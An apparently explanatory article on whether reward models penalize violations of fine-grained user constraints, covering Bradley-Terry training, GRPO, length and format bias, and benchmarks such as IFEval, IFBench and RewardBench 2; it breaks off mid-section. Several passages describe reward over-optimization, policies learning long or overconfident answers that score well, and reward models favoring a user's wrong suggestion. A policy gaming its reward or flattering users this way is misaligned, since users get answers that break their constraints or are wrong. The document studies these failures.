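# Can reward models reliably penalize violations of fine-grained user constraints?

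## Reward models, constraints and violations

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a score for how good the answer is, usually a single number. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers and to train the language model that writes them, which researchers call the policy. Reward models became a standard tool through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique best known from ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can respond to questions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

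Users often attach explicit conditions, or constraints, to a request, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. An answer that breaks a constraint is a violation. A reward model trained on general preferences may or may not give violations lower scores.

A user might ask a model to "Explain tides in under 100 words, no bullet points, do not use the word 'gravity'". A plain answer that meets all three constraints might be: "The Moon pulls hardest on the side of the Earth that faces it, so the sea there bulges out. A second bulge forms on the far side. The Earth turns through both bulges each day, which is why most coasts get two high tides."

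A more polished answer might read: "Twice a day the ocean climbs the shore and falls back. The Moon's gravity draws the nearest water towards it, while the water on the far side, held less tightly, lags behind, and the Earth carries every coastline through both swells. When the Sun and the Moon line up, at new and full moon, their pulls combine and the tides run highest." This answer explains more and reads better, but it contains the forbidden word.

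Suppose a reward model that ignores constraints gives the plain answer 1.0 and the polished one 2.5 (the numbers are invented). A 0.5-point penalty for the violation lowers the polished answer to 2.0, so it still ranks first and the user still gets the forbidden word. A 2-point penalty lowers it to 0.5, and the plain answer ranks first. To penalize a violation, the model must therefore lower the score because of the breach, and by enough to change which answer ranks first. The penalty must exceed the lead that the violating answer earned by its style and detail, which is 1.5 points here.

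Whether violating a constraint should outweigh quality depends on what the user wants. A user who asked for "something short" might well prefer a well-written answer of 130 words to a worse one that is shorter, but the longer answer is no use to someone pasting it into a form that cuts text off at 100 words.

### Training a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model outputs a single number with no explanation. To build one, developers usually take an existing language model and add a linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into a score. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected by a person or a program.

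The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes the loss

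$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The polished answer scores 2.5 and the plain one 1.0, a difference of 1.5, so the model gives the polished answer an 82% chance of winning. If the annotator picked it, the loss is 0.20 and the scores change little. If the annotator picked the plain answer because of the word "gravity", the loss is 1.70, and the training step raises the plain answer's score and lowers the polished one's. Once the plain answer leads by half a point, the model gives it a 62% chance of winning and the loss is down to 0.47.

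The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2.5 on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer broke a rule, and no threshold separates compliant answers from violations. Researchers have to compare scores to learn how a violation affects a scalar reward model's output.

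### Judges

A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers, without special training. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It instructs the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must give a short explanation, then name a winner or declare a tie. Following a constraint is therefore one consideration among many. The prompt also instructs the judge to disregard the length of the answers, which is a sensible guard against padding but awkward when the user has set a word limit.

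A developer can give a judge a checklist of the user's constraints and prompt it to return a yes or no for each one instead of an overall verdict. A scalar reward model returns only a single number, which has to reflect style, accuracy and every constraint.

Generative reward models, which write out a judgment before they commit to a preference, fall between prompted judges and scalar models. *RightDiff* (2026) treats them as a third family. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits them with better accuracy and interpretability than scalar models, while Lambert, in the book's September 2026 edition, still says they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model tests. Both statements concern preferences in general, and neither shows which kind of model catches more violations.

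### Two uses of the score

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

Suppose the policy writes four answers about tides, and the reward model's scores already include small deductions for violations. The polished answer with "gravity" scores 2.0, a bulleted one 1.8, one of 130 words 1.2, and the plain compliant one 1.0. Best-of-4 returns the answer with "gravity". The compliant answer would win only if the reward model deducted more than another 1.0 from the first answer, 0.8 from the bulleted one and 0.2 from the long one. A larger N raises the chance of sampling a good answer, but also of sampling an attractive violation that the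 reward model fails to detect.

The other use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and GRPO converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

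$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's scores and s is their standard deviation. An answer above the group's mean gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely; one below the mean gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. (The full algorithm also limits how far the policy can move in one step and how far it can drift from its starting point.)

For the four tide answers the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.41. The advantages are +1.21 for the answer with "gravity", +0.73 for the bulleted one, −0.73 for the long one and −1.21 for the plain one. Training on this group would lower the probability of the plain answer, the only compliant one, more than that of any other. GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so even when an answer does lose its lead because of a violation, the forbidden word is penalized no more than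 the words around it.

Because GRPO subtracts the mean, a penalty that falls equally on every answer in the group cancels out. If all four answers contained the banned word "gravity" and each lost 2 points for it, the policy would learn nothing about the ban. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can amplify a small penalty. If four answers are of equal quality, but three score 1.5 and the fourth scores 1.4 because of a violation, the fourth receives an advantage of −1.73. A small penalty can therefore have a large effect on training when the answers are otherwise alike, but almost none when they differ widely in style and detail. Variants of GRPO that drop the division lose this amplification, and *OR Else* (2026) notes more generally that the advantage estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

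### Constraints and quality

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into hard and soft. Simple rules can check hard constraints, such as those on length, format or keywords (e.g. "under 100 words"). Checking soft constraints, such as those on style or content (e.g. "suitable for a nervous ten-year-old"), requires understanding the answer's meaning. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer met one constraint.

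In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a program can fully verify very few instructions. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the policy puts the sentence in bold, an exact text match fails because of the formatting marks, though most readers would say the email complied. In the tides prompt, a search for "gravity" passes an answer that uses "gravitational", which the user may or may not have meant to allow.

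Four kinds of constraint matter most here. Format constraints govern layout, such as forbidding bullet points or requiring valid JSON, a data format that other programs read. Length constraints set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Wording constraints require or forbid particular words. System-prompt rules appear in the system prompt, which is text that the company deploying a model places ahead of the user's messages. These rules may concern length, format, wording or something softer, such as which topics to avoid. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) includes prioritizing the system prompt over the user's requests as part of the task. A reward model may therefore have to judge a response against a rule that came from someone other than the user and appears many messages back.

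Constraint satisfaction is the share of constraints that an answer meets. With n constraints, Wen and colleagues write it as

$$r_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

where $j_k$ is 1 if answer y meets constraint k and 0 if it does not. The plain tide answer scores 3/3 and the polished one 2/3. A stricter count gives credit only when an answer meets every constraint, which turns these into 1 and 0.

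Response quality is how well an answer serves the request, leaving the constraints aside, and it can conflict with compliance. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A good recipe repeats "cream", so a compliant answer is unlikely to be a good recipe. To measure quality separately, they deleted the constraint from each prompt and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answer served what remained. The tides prompt creates less conflict, since an excellent answer can clearly be written in under 100 words without "gravity". When such an answer exists, preserving quality does not justify a reward model's preference for a violation.

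### IFEval and IFBench

The best-known tests of constraint following evaluate the policy and don't involve a reward model. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval from 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as forbidden words, word limits, an exact number of bullet points and a ban on commas. To produce its 541 prompts, they added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

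IFEval has strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the policy wrote it. Loose scoring is meant to keep harmless formatting and added opening or closing lines from failing an answer. It tries every combination of three edits (removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line), including no edit, and passes the answer if any of the eight resulting versions passes. Zhou and colleagues warn that this lets some real violations through. For example, a 104-word answer about tides that opens with the line "Sure, here is a short explanation of tides:" breaks the word limit, but it passes under loose scoring because deleting that line leaves 96 words. In their 2023 test, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. It met 83.6% of individual constraints under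 strict scoring.

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, some of them with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, suspected that developers had tuned their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types in seven categories. One requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. They attached these constraints to 300 real user prompts that had never been public, and checked by hand that each constraint suited its prompt. Strict and loose scoring work much as in IFEval. The constraint comes either with the request or in a later message that asks the model to rewrite an earlier answer. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Both benchmarks remain in use, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction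 Following* (2026) reports strict accuracy on each.

A high score on either shows that a policy follows constraints, but not whether any reward model would have noticed if the policy had failed. The checking programs are still useful for testing reward models, because they can label answers as compliant or not. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses constraints from IFBench (Ai2) in this way.

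A second benchmark called IFBench, from Tsinghua, appeared in the same year, and this one does test reward models. It has 444 instructions with two answers each, and the reward model has to pick the answer that follows the instruction better. The "IFBench" results that Peng and colleagues report are from this benchmark.

### Three senses of "reliable"

The narrowest sense is detection, meaning whether the reward model registers the violation at all. A researcher can test a judge by comparing its yes or no on each constraint with a verifier's or a person's. A scalar reward model has to be tested indirectly, for example by replacing "the Moon's gravity" with "the Moon's pull" in the polished tide answer, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the score rises. Accuracy alone can make a poor detector look good, because most answers meet most constraints. In the data of Wen and colleagues,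 people marked 74.6% of constraints as followed, so a judge that always said "followed" would be right about three times in four without ever catching a violation.

Best-of-N and GRPO directly use a reward model's ranking of answers, so the compliant answer must score above the one that breaks the constraint. Wen and colleagues rightly treat ranking as a separate capability from verifying single constraints. A reward model that takes half a point off for "gravity" detects the violation but still ranks the tide answers wrongly. The opposite failure, ranking the answers correctly without detecting the violation, is harder to spot. A reward model that favors short, simple sentences would put the plain answer first without registering the forbidden word, then get the next pair wrong if the violating answer used short, simple sentences.

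The most demanding sense concerns training. The answers in a benchmark are fixed, but a policy under training keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score. Lambert describes the usual result, over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while actual quality improves for a time and then declines, for instance because the policy has learned to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. On a prompt with a word limit, writing long answers is itself a violation. Malik and colleagues conclude from their own training runs that a good benchmark score is necessary for strong RLHF training but does not guarantee it. A reward model could correctly rank the two tide answers and every other pair in a benchmark, yet still score an answer too highly when it uses "gravitational" or attaches a table to 99 words of text, because no test pair contained such an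 answer.

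## Why a reward learned from preferences can miss a violation

Whether an answer breaks a rule depends on both the prompt and the answer. The polished tide answer violates a constraint only because the user banned the word "gravity", and it would be a faultless reply to "Explain tides" without the ban. A reward model can detect the answer's length, fluency and formatting from the answer alone.

The difference becomes exact if a score splits into three parts:

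$$r(x,y) = c(x) + a(y) + m(x,y)$$

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The first part, c(x), raises or lowers every answer to a prompt together, so Bradley-Terry training, which uses only score differences, leaves it unconstrained, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note in *Poolwise* (2026). The second, a(y), is what an answer earns by itself, for instance through length, bold type or a confident tone. Everything that depends on how the answer fits the prompt goes into m(x,y). A reward model could put a general penalty for the word "gravity" into a(y), but that would be wrong for almost every other prompt about physics. The penalty for breaking the ban belongs in m(x,y).

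*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the last two parts the prompt-free reward and the prompt-related reward, and explains why training may produce little prompt-related reward. The possible answers vastly outnumber the pairs in any dataset, so a given pair of answers typically appears only once, with one prompt. To lower the loss, the reward model only has to widen the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, and it can do that without using the prompt.

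Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add in *RRM* that both answers in a training pair are on topic, so the data contain no mismatched prompts and answers that would reveal whether a model ignores the prompt. If 80% of winning answers are longer, a model that only counts tokens is right 80% of the time. They also prove that ordinary training cannot always distinguish the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of an artifact such as its length. The proof uses the extreme case in which quality and the artifact correlate perfectly, so weights that credit only quality predict exactly the same choices as weights that also credit the artifact. The correlation is rarely perfect in real data, so the proof shows that this confusion is possible but not how common it is.

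### Why length comes first

Few pairs in a preference dataset may contain any information about compliance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one prompt in ten carries a constraint, and each of its two answers meets the constraint 80% of the time, independently. The answers then differ in compliance in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the pairs with a constraint, or 3.2% of the whole dataset. The other 96.8% of pairs contain no information about compliance, while nearly every pair differs in length. Better policies reduce the share further. If answers meet their constraints 95% of the time, fewer than 1% of all pairs differ in compliance.

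At the start of training, when the model gives every answer an even chance, the first step changes the weight of a feature in proportion to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E[\phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})]$$

The difference in brackets is +1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 if they tie. If the longer answer wins 60% of all pairs, the result for length is ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. If the compliant answer also wins 60% of the pairs that differ in compliance, but those are only 3.2% of all pairs, the result is 0.0032. The raters care equally about both features, yet the initial push towards length is about 31 times as strong. The two weights would end up about equal with unlimited training, but real training stops well before that.

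The calculation treats compliance as a single ready-made feature, which could make it wrong in either direction. A banned word and a banned bullet point look nothing alike, so a network that has to learn each kind of violation separately gets even less signal for each. On the other hand, the language model underneath the reward model already follows instructions fairly well, so it may already have an internal representation of "instruction broken". If it does, a modest number of preference pairs could teach the reward model to penalize violations.

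A researcher could run IFEval-style checking programs over a public preference dataset to measure the share of pairs in which one answer passes and the other fails. This share is more useful than the share of prompts with a constraint, and it can be much smaller.

### A penalty that is too small

Even perfect learning may not be enough. Suppose that raters, comparing answers that are otherwise equally good, choose the compliant one 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula the learned penalty for a violation is then

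$$\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$$

If the violating answer's polish adds 0.8 to its reward, it still wins by 0.4 after the penalty. The reward model has accurately reproduced the raters' weak preference for compliance. For the penalty to outweigh the polish, raters would have to choose the compliant answer about seven times in ten.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a lead of this size. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, give the usual objective, which for a single prompt is

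$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

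Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much higher the first answer scores. If the violating answer scores 0.4 higher and β is 0.5, the factor is e^0.8, or about 2.2. A policy that used to write the two answers equally often would now write the violating one 69% of the time. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 55, and the policy would write the violating answer 98% of the time.

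### What raters notice

The 60% in the example could come from raters who see the violation and mostly don't mind, or from raters who mind very much but rarely check for it, and the reward model would get the same labels either way. If the second group catches one violation in five, always rejects the answer containing it, and otherwise chooses at random, the compliant answer wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time.

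In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group rate the overall quality of the same answers. One of the ten errors was failing to meet a format or length requirement in the prompt. The first group marked this error in 1.1% to 5.0% of answers, depending on which system had written them.

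In a second experiment, the researchers checked a sample themselves and found that the crowdworkers had missed most factual errors. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. But the crowdworkers marked format errors in 3.2% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found none, and they flagged more format errors than the researchers did in four of the five tones of writing tested.

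This is weak evidence about constraints, because many of the prompts were of the form "Can you tell me how to…" or an article followed by "Generate a summary:", which leave little to violate. The crowdworkers were also told to look for format errors, while ordinary preference raters often have no list of errors to check. When crowdworkers checked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of raters who had never seen the list. A developer who wants preferences to reflect constraints could therefore have raters check the constraints first.

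Whether raters notice a violation probably also depends on how much effort it takes to check. Hosking and colleagues found much better agreement between raters on refusals (0.94) than on factual errors (0.64), and attributed the gap to the effort of checking facts. By the same reasoning, a rater would easily see a forbidden bullet list but would have to count words to find that an answer has 104 instead of 100.

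### Length and format bias, 2023 to 2026

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied what reward models of that time learned from three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, StackExchange contains answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote a deliberately better and a deliberately worse reply. A reward model seems unlikely to learn much about word limits from any of them.

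A rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the labels respectively. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the trained models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. To find out how a mild imbalance in the labels becomes a strong preference, Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair through several passes over the data, recording the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For most pairs the average difference stayed near zero, so the models had barely learned to separate them. The researchers then grouped the pairs by that average and counted how often the chosen answer was the longer one. This proportion rose steadily from the pairs the model got confidently wrong, where the chosen answer was usually shorter, to those it got confidently right, where it was usually longer. The models had apparently learned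 to favor length from a small set of easy pairs and learned little from the rest.

Under a maximum word limit, the compliant answer is often the shorter one, so these pairs would tend to be among those the models confidently misjudged.

The researchers also tried removing the imbalance by discarding pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common. The results differed by dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy before → after | Correlation with length before → after |
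|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| StackExchange | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

After balancing for length, almost nothing remained of what the reward model had learned on WebGPT. The StackExchange model had also learned something besides length, and the RLCD model still gave longer answers higher rewards. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies on the original rewards, only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from something other than longer answers, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange.

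Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than toward them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. For each grade-school math question, they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded, but all five showed a significant gap. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answer was of normal length but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias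 toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection.

The effect of length is also smaller than it was in 2023, though the prompts and methods differ. With 64 answers per prompt on general requests, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

A reward model that gives long answers lower scores can appear to enforce word limits if it is tested only on maximum limits. A prompt that asks for at least 500 words can reveal that the model is penalizing length regardless of the limit.

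Format and tone can affect scores in the same way. Liu and colleagues list bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" among the artifacts a reward model can learn. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty, which would work against a system prompt that tells a medical assistant to state its doubts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model preferred August 2, 1776 to July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The preference flipped after the researchers appended a warning to the August 2 answer and a sentence calling the July 4 answer helpful and safe.

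Removing such biases does not necessarily help a reward model enforce constraints. Li and colleagues train a reward model to predict preferences while minimizing the information its internal state carries about a chosen attribute, such as which answer is longer. Removing all information about length would make a word limit impossible to enforce, because the model could not compare an answer's length with the user's limit. In practice, a weight in the loss balances removing this information against predicting preferences. Fein and colleagues instead find the direction in the model's internal state that separates padded from concise answers, and subtract it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, but that average covers many kinds of prompt and would change little even if the model lost its ability to enforce word limits.

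Removing one bias may also introduce another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Swapping or removing the prompt

If m(x,y) is small, changing the prompt should have little effect on which of two answers wins. Mao and colleagues tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, using two datasets from its training. They computed the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, then recomputed it after replacing the prompt with random others from the same dataset. The new gaps centered around the original values. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a similar result for step-by-step solutions, where deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting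 parts of the solution did.

These models may still use the prompt. Under a random prompt both answers are off topic, and if each loses five points for that, the gap between their scores stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski avoid this cancellation by scoring a response under wrong prompts and measuring how far its own score drops. But a reward model could do well on that check and still give no weight to the prompt when it ranks two answers that are both about tides. To penalize constraint violations, it must use the prompt to rank answers on the same topic.

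Fein and colleagues have clearer evidence that the prompt can change a ranking. They took questions where a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then scored the user's suggestion above the correct option in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The answers were the same, so the added suggestion must have caused the reversals. The m(x,y) of these models is evidently not empty, but part of it rewards agreement with the user's opinion.

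Reward scores can rise with compliance partly because some prompts, perhaps the easier ones, get both higher scores and more compliant answers. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled six answers to each IFEval prompt and kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. For six reward models, the share of selected answers that met every constraint fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, although the subtraction cannot change the ranking within any prompt. Part of the link between score and compliance therefore came from differences between prompts, and a correlation computed across prompts would overstate how well the reward model detects violations.

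Some training methods try to strengthen the part of the reward that depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues train first on pairs in which the prompt-free parts of the two scores are close, which should favor pairs of similar answers that differ in compliance. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) separates the intention behind the prompt from context-free features of the answer and steers the reward towards the intention. Whether this second method helps with constraints depends on how it represents the intention. For example, a summary of the tides prompt could keep "explain tides" but lose the ban on one word.

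### Counting words and letters

Some violations would be hard to penalize even with ideal preference data. Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. These numbers don't show how the tokens are spelled, so a model must have learned each token's spelling before it can check a rule such as "use no word containing the letter e".

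A reward model may also miss small violations of a word limit. It can infer roughly how long an answer is from the positions of its tokens, and the direction that Fein and colleagues found shows that information about length affects the score. But the answers in their study averaged 171 and 477 words, whereas enforcing a 100-word limit requires distinguishing 99 words from 101. Suppose English text averages 0.75 words per token, with individual answers ranging from 0.70 to 0.80. An answer of 133 tokens could then have anywhere from 93 to 106 words. A reward model that relies on token positions could detect that a 300-word answer is too long, but could not reliably tell whether an answer near the limit exceeds it.

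A scalar reward model also has to score a response in one pass, without writing anything down. A judge that writes out its reasoning can at least number the words, and a short program can count them exactly. This is one reason to compare the two methods on such constraints.

A user's word limit also creates a sharp cutoff, where one extra word can turn a compliant answer into a violation, and the cutoff changes with every prompt. A general preference for shorter or longer answers cannot reproduce this cutoff, because that preference is gradual and the same for all prompts. Human labels don't help much near the cutoff either. If the limit is 100 words, raters who don't count will label a 99-word and a 101-word answer more or less at random.

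### Training on pairs that differ only in compliance

One reply to the shortcut argument is to add better data. In a pair of answers that match in length, style and accuracy but differ in compliance, only compliance predicts the label. A program can also label the pairs more consistently than hurried raters do. If the compliant answer wins 99% of the time, the fitted penalty for a violation is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, far more than the 0.8 for polish in the earlier example.

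There is evidence that adding training pairs changes what a reward model learns. Liu and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer taken from another prompt, and pairs of two irrelevant answers labelled as ties. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Singhal and colleagues tried a simpler version on WebGPT and cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose by one point. But both methods teach relevance. If a prompt about tides sets a 100-word limit, a 130-word answer about tides is still preferred to an answer about taxes, so these pairs don't teach the model to penalize the extra 30 words.

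Pairs made for compliance can introduce shortcuts of their own. If a program creates each violation by inserting a sentence with the forbidden word, the violating answer is always longer, and the reward model can learn to prefer the shorter one. If "gravity" appears only as a forbidden word, the model can learn to dislike "gravity". A way around both problems is to use the same two answers twice, once with a prompt that forbids the word and once with a prompt that requires it, and to reverse the label. Let d be the difference between the two answers' prompt-free rewards. If the model uses only the answers, its total loss on the two examples is

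$$\log(1+e^{-d}) + \log(1+e^{d})$$

which is smallest at d = 0, where the model gives each answer an even chance. To do any better it has to use the prompt. (Researchers have also used this kind of reversal to test finished reward models, particularly with length instructions.)

One could test the reply directly by training several reward models that differ only in the share of such pairs in their training data, for example 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training experiments addressed a different question but are a good template. They varied one part of the training target while keeping the base model and number of updates the same, and ran each version with the same five random seeds. The evaluation should compare plain compliant answers with polished violating ones, include both minimum and maximum lengths, and cover some types of constraint that were left out of training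 entirely.

If the penalty grew with the number of training pairs, including for constraint types left out of training, lack of data would be the main explanation for missed violations. If it grew only for the types in training, the model would have learned a list of rules instead of learning to check answers against the prompt in general. If the model penalized forbidden words and grossly long answers but not an answer two words over the limit, the remaining problem would be counting, which more pairs of the same kind might not solve.

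## Benchmark tests with answers labelled by code

RewardBench 2 and the older Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) test reward models on answers that programs have labelled as following or violating constraints. RewardBench 2 does this in a subset called Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF).

### How Precise IF works

Malik and colleagues took 160 unpublished prompts from WildChat, a project that collects chatbot conversations with the users' consent. They added one constraint from IFBench (Ai2) to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u". They checked by hand that each constraint suited its prompt, since a rule about variable names, for instance, makes sense only in a programming question.

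Five strong language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. Verifier functions labelled each answer compliant or violating, and the researchers grouped one compliant answer with three violating ones for each prompt. Under Ai2's published scoring rule for the benchmark, a reward model succeeds on a prompt only if it scores the compliant answer above all three others. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, while a program with the right verifier would score 100%, because the verifier assigned the labels.

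In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers trace the word to the Greek *politikos*. One of the violating answers ends with three emoji but does not put one after each sentence, so a reward model that only checks for emoji could easily rank it too high.

The four answers to a prompt always come from the same language model. Malik and colleagues chose this design because it isn't obvious whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than an excellent one that violates it. If GPT-4o had written the violating answers and a much weaker model the compliant one, a reward model that preferred GPT-4o's answers might have agreed with many users. When one model writes all four, the answers are of roughly equal quality and differ mainly in compliance. The design also removes a bias that the researchers found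 in a separate experiment, where reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on.

For the same reason, they dropped constraints that tend to ruin an answer. One required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Text that obeys this rule is barely readable, so a reward model could reasonably give it a low score. The researchers also checked every remaining example by hand to make sure meeting the constraint had not made the answer worse.

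### The published scores

Malik and colleagues list results for the 21 models with the highest averages on the whole benchmark. Some of them are:

| Model | Kind | Precise IF | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 66.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 61.9% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 57.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 54.4% | 90.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 50.0% | 94.0% |
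| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 41.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 41.9% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar | 37.5% | 96.9% |

All the models in this table except the top three score between 35% and 55% on Precise IF. All 21 score lower on it than on any of the other five subsets, and 17 score above 90% on safety.

The gap fits the earlier distinction between the part of a score that depends on the answer alone and the part that depends on how well the answer fits the prompt. Each safety example contains one refusal and three answers that comply with a harmful request, and the refusal is always the right choice. A reward model could do well by scoring refusals high and harmful text low, even if its scores depended little on the prompt. On Precise IF, the constraint changes from prompt to prompt, so no general preference like this will work for every prompt.

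When Malik and colleagues write that leading models score below 40% on Precise IF, they are referring to models that led the original RewardBench, so the statement is consistent with the 66.3% in their table. Three older reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 27B score between 35.0% and 37.5%.

With only 160 prompts, the scores are imprecise. For the best model, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is

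$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.663 \times 0.337}{160}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 59% to 74%. Skywork's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro amounts to about seven prompts and could easily be luck. Its lead over its sibling built on Qwen3-8B is 26 prompts, which is much harder to put down to chance. By the same arithmetic, a model that guesses would score between 18% and 32% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the 35% at the bottom of the list is probably better than guessing.

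### Effects of the base model and training data

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 scalar reward models, varying the underlying language model, the preference data and the training settings. They used two preference datasets, one from Ai2's open training project Tulu 3 and one from Skywork. They report the best reward model for each combination of language model and data.

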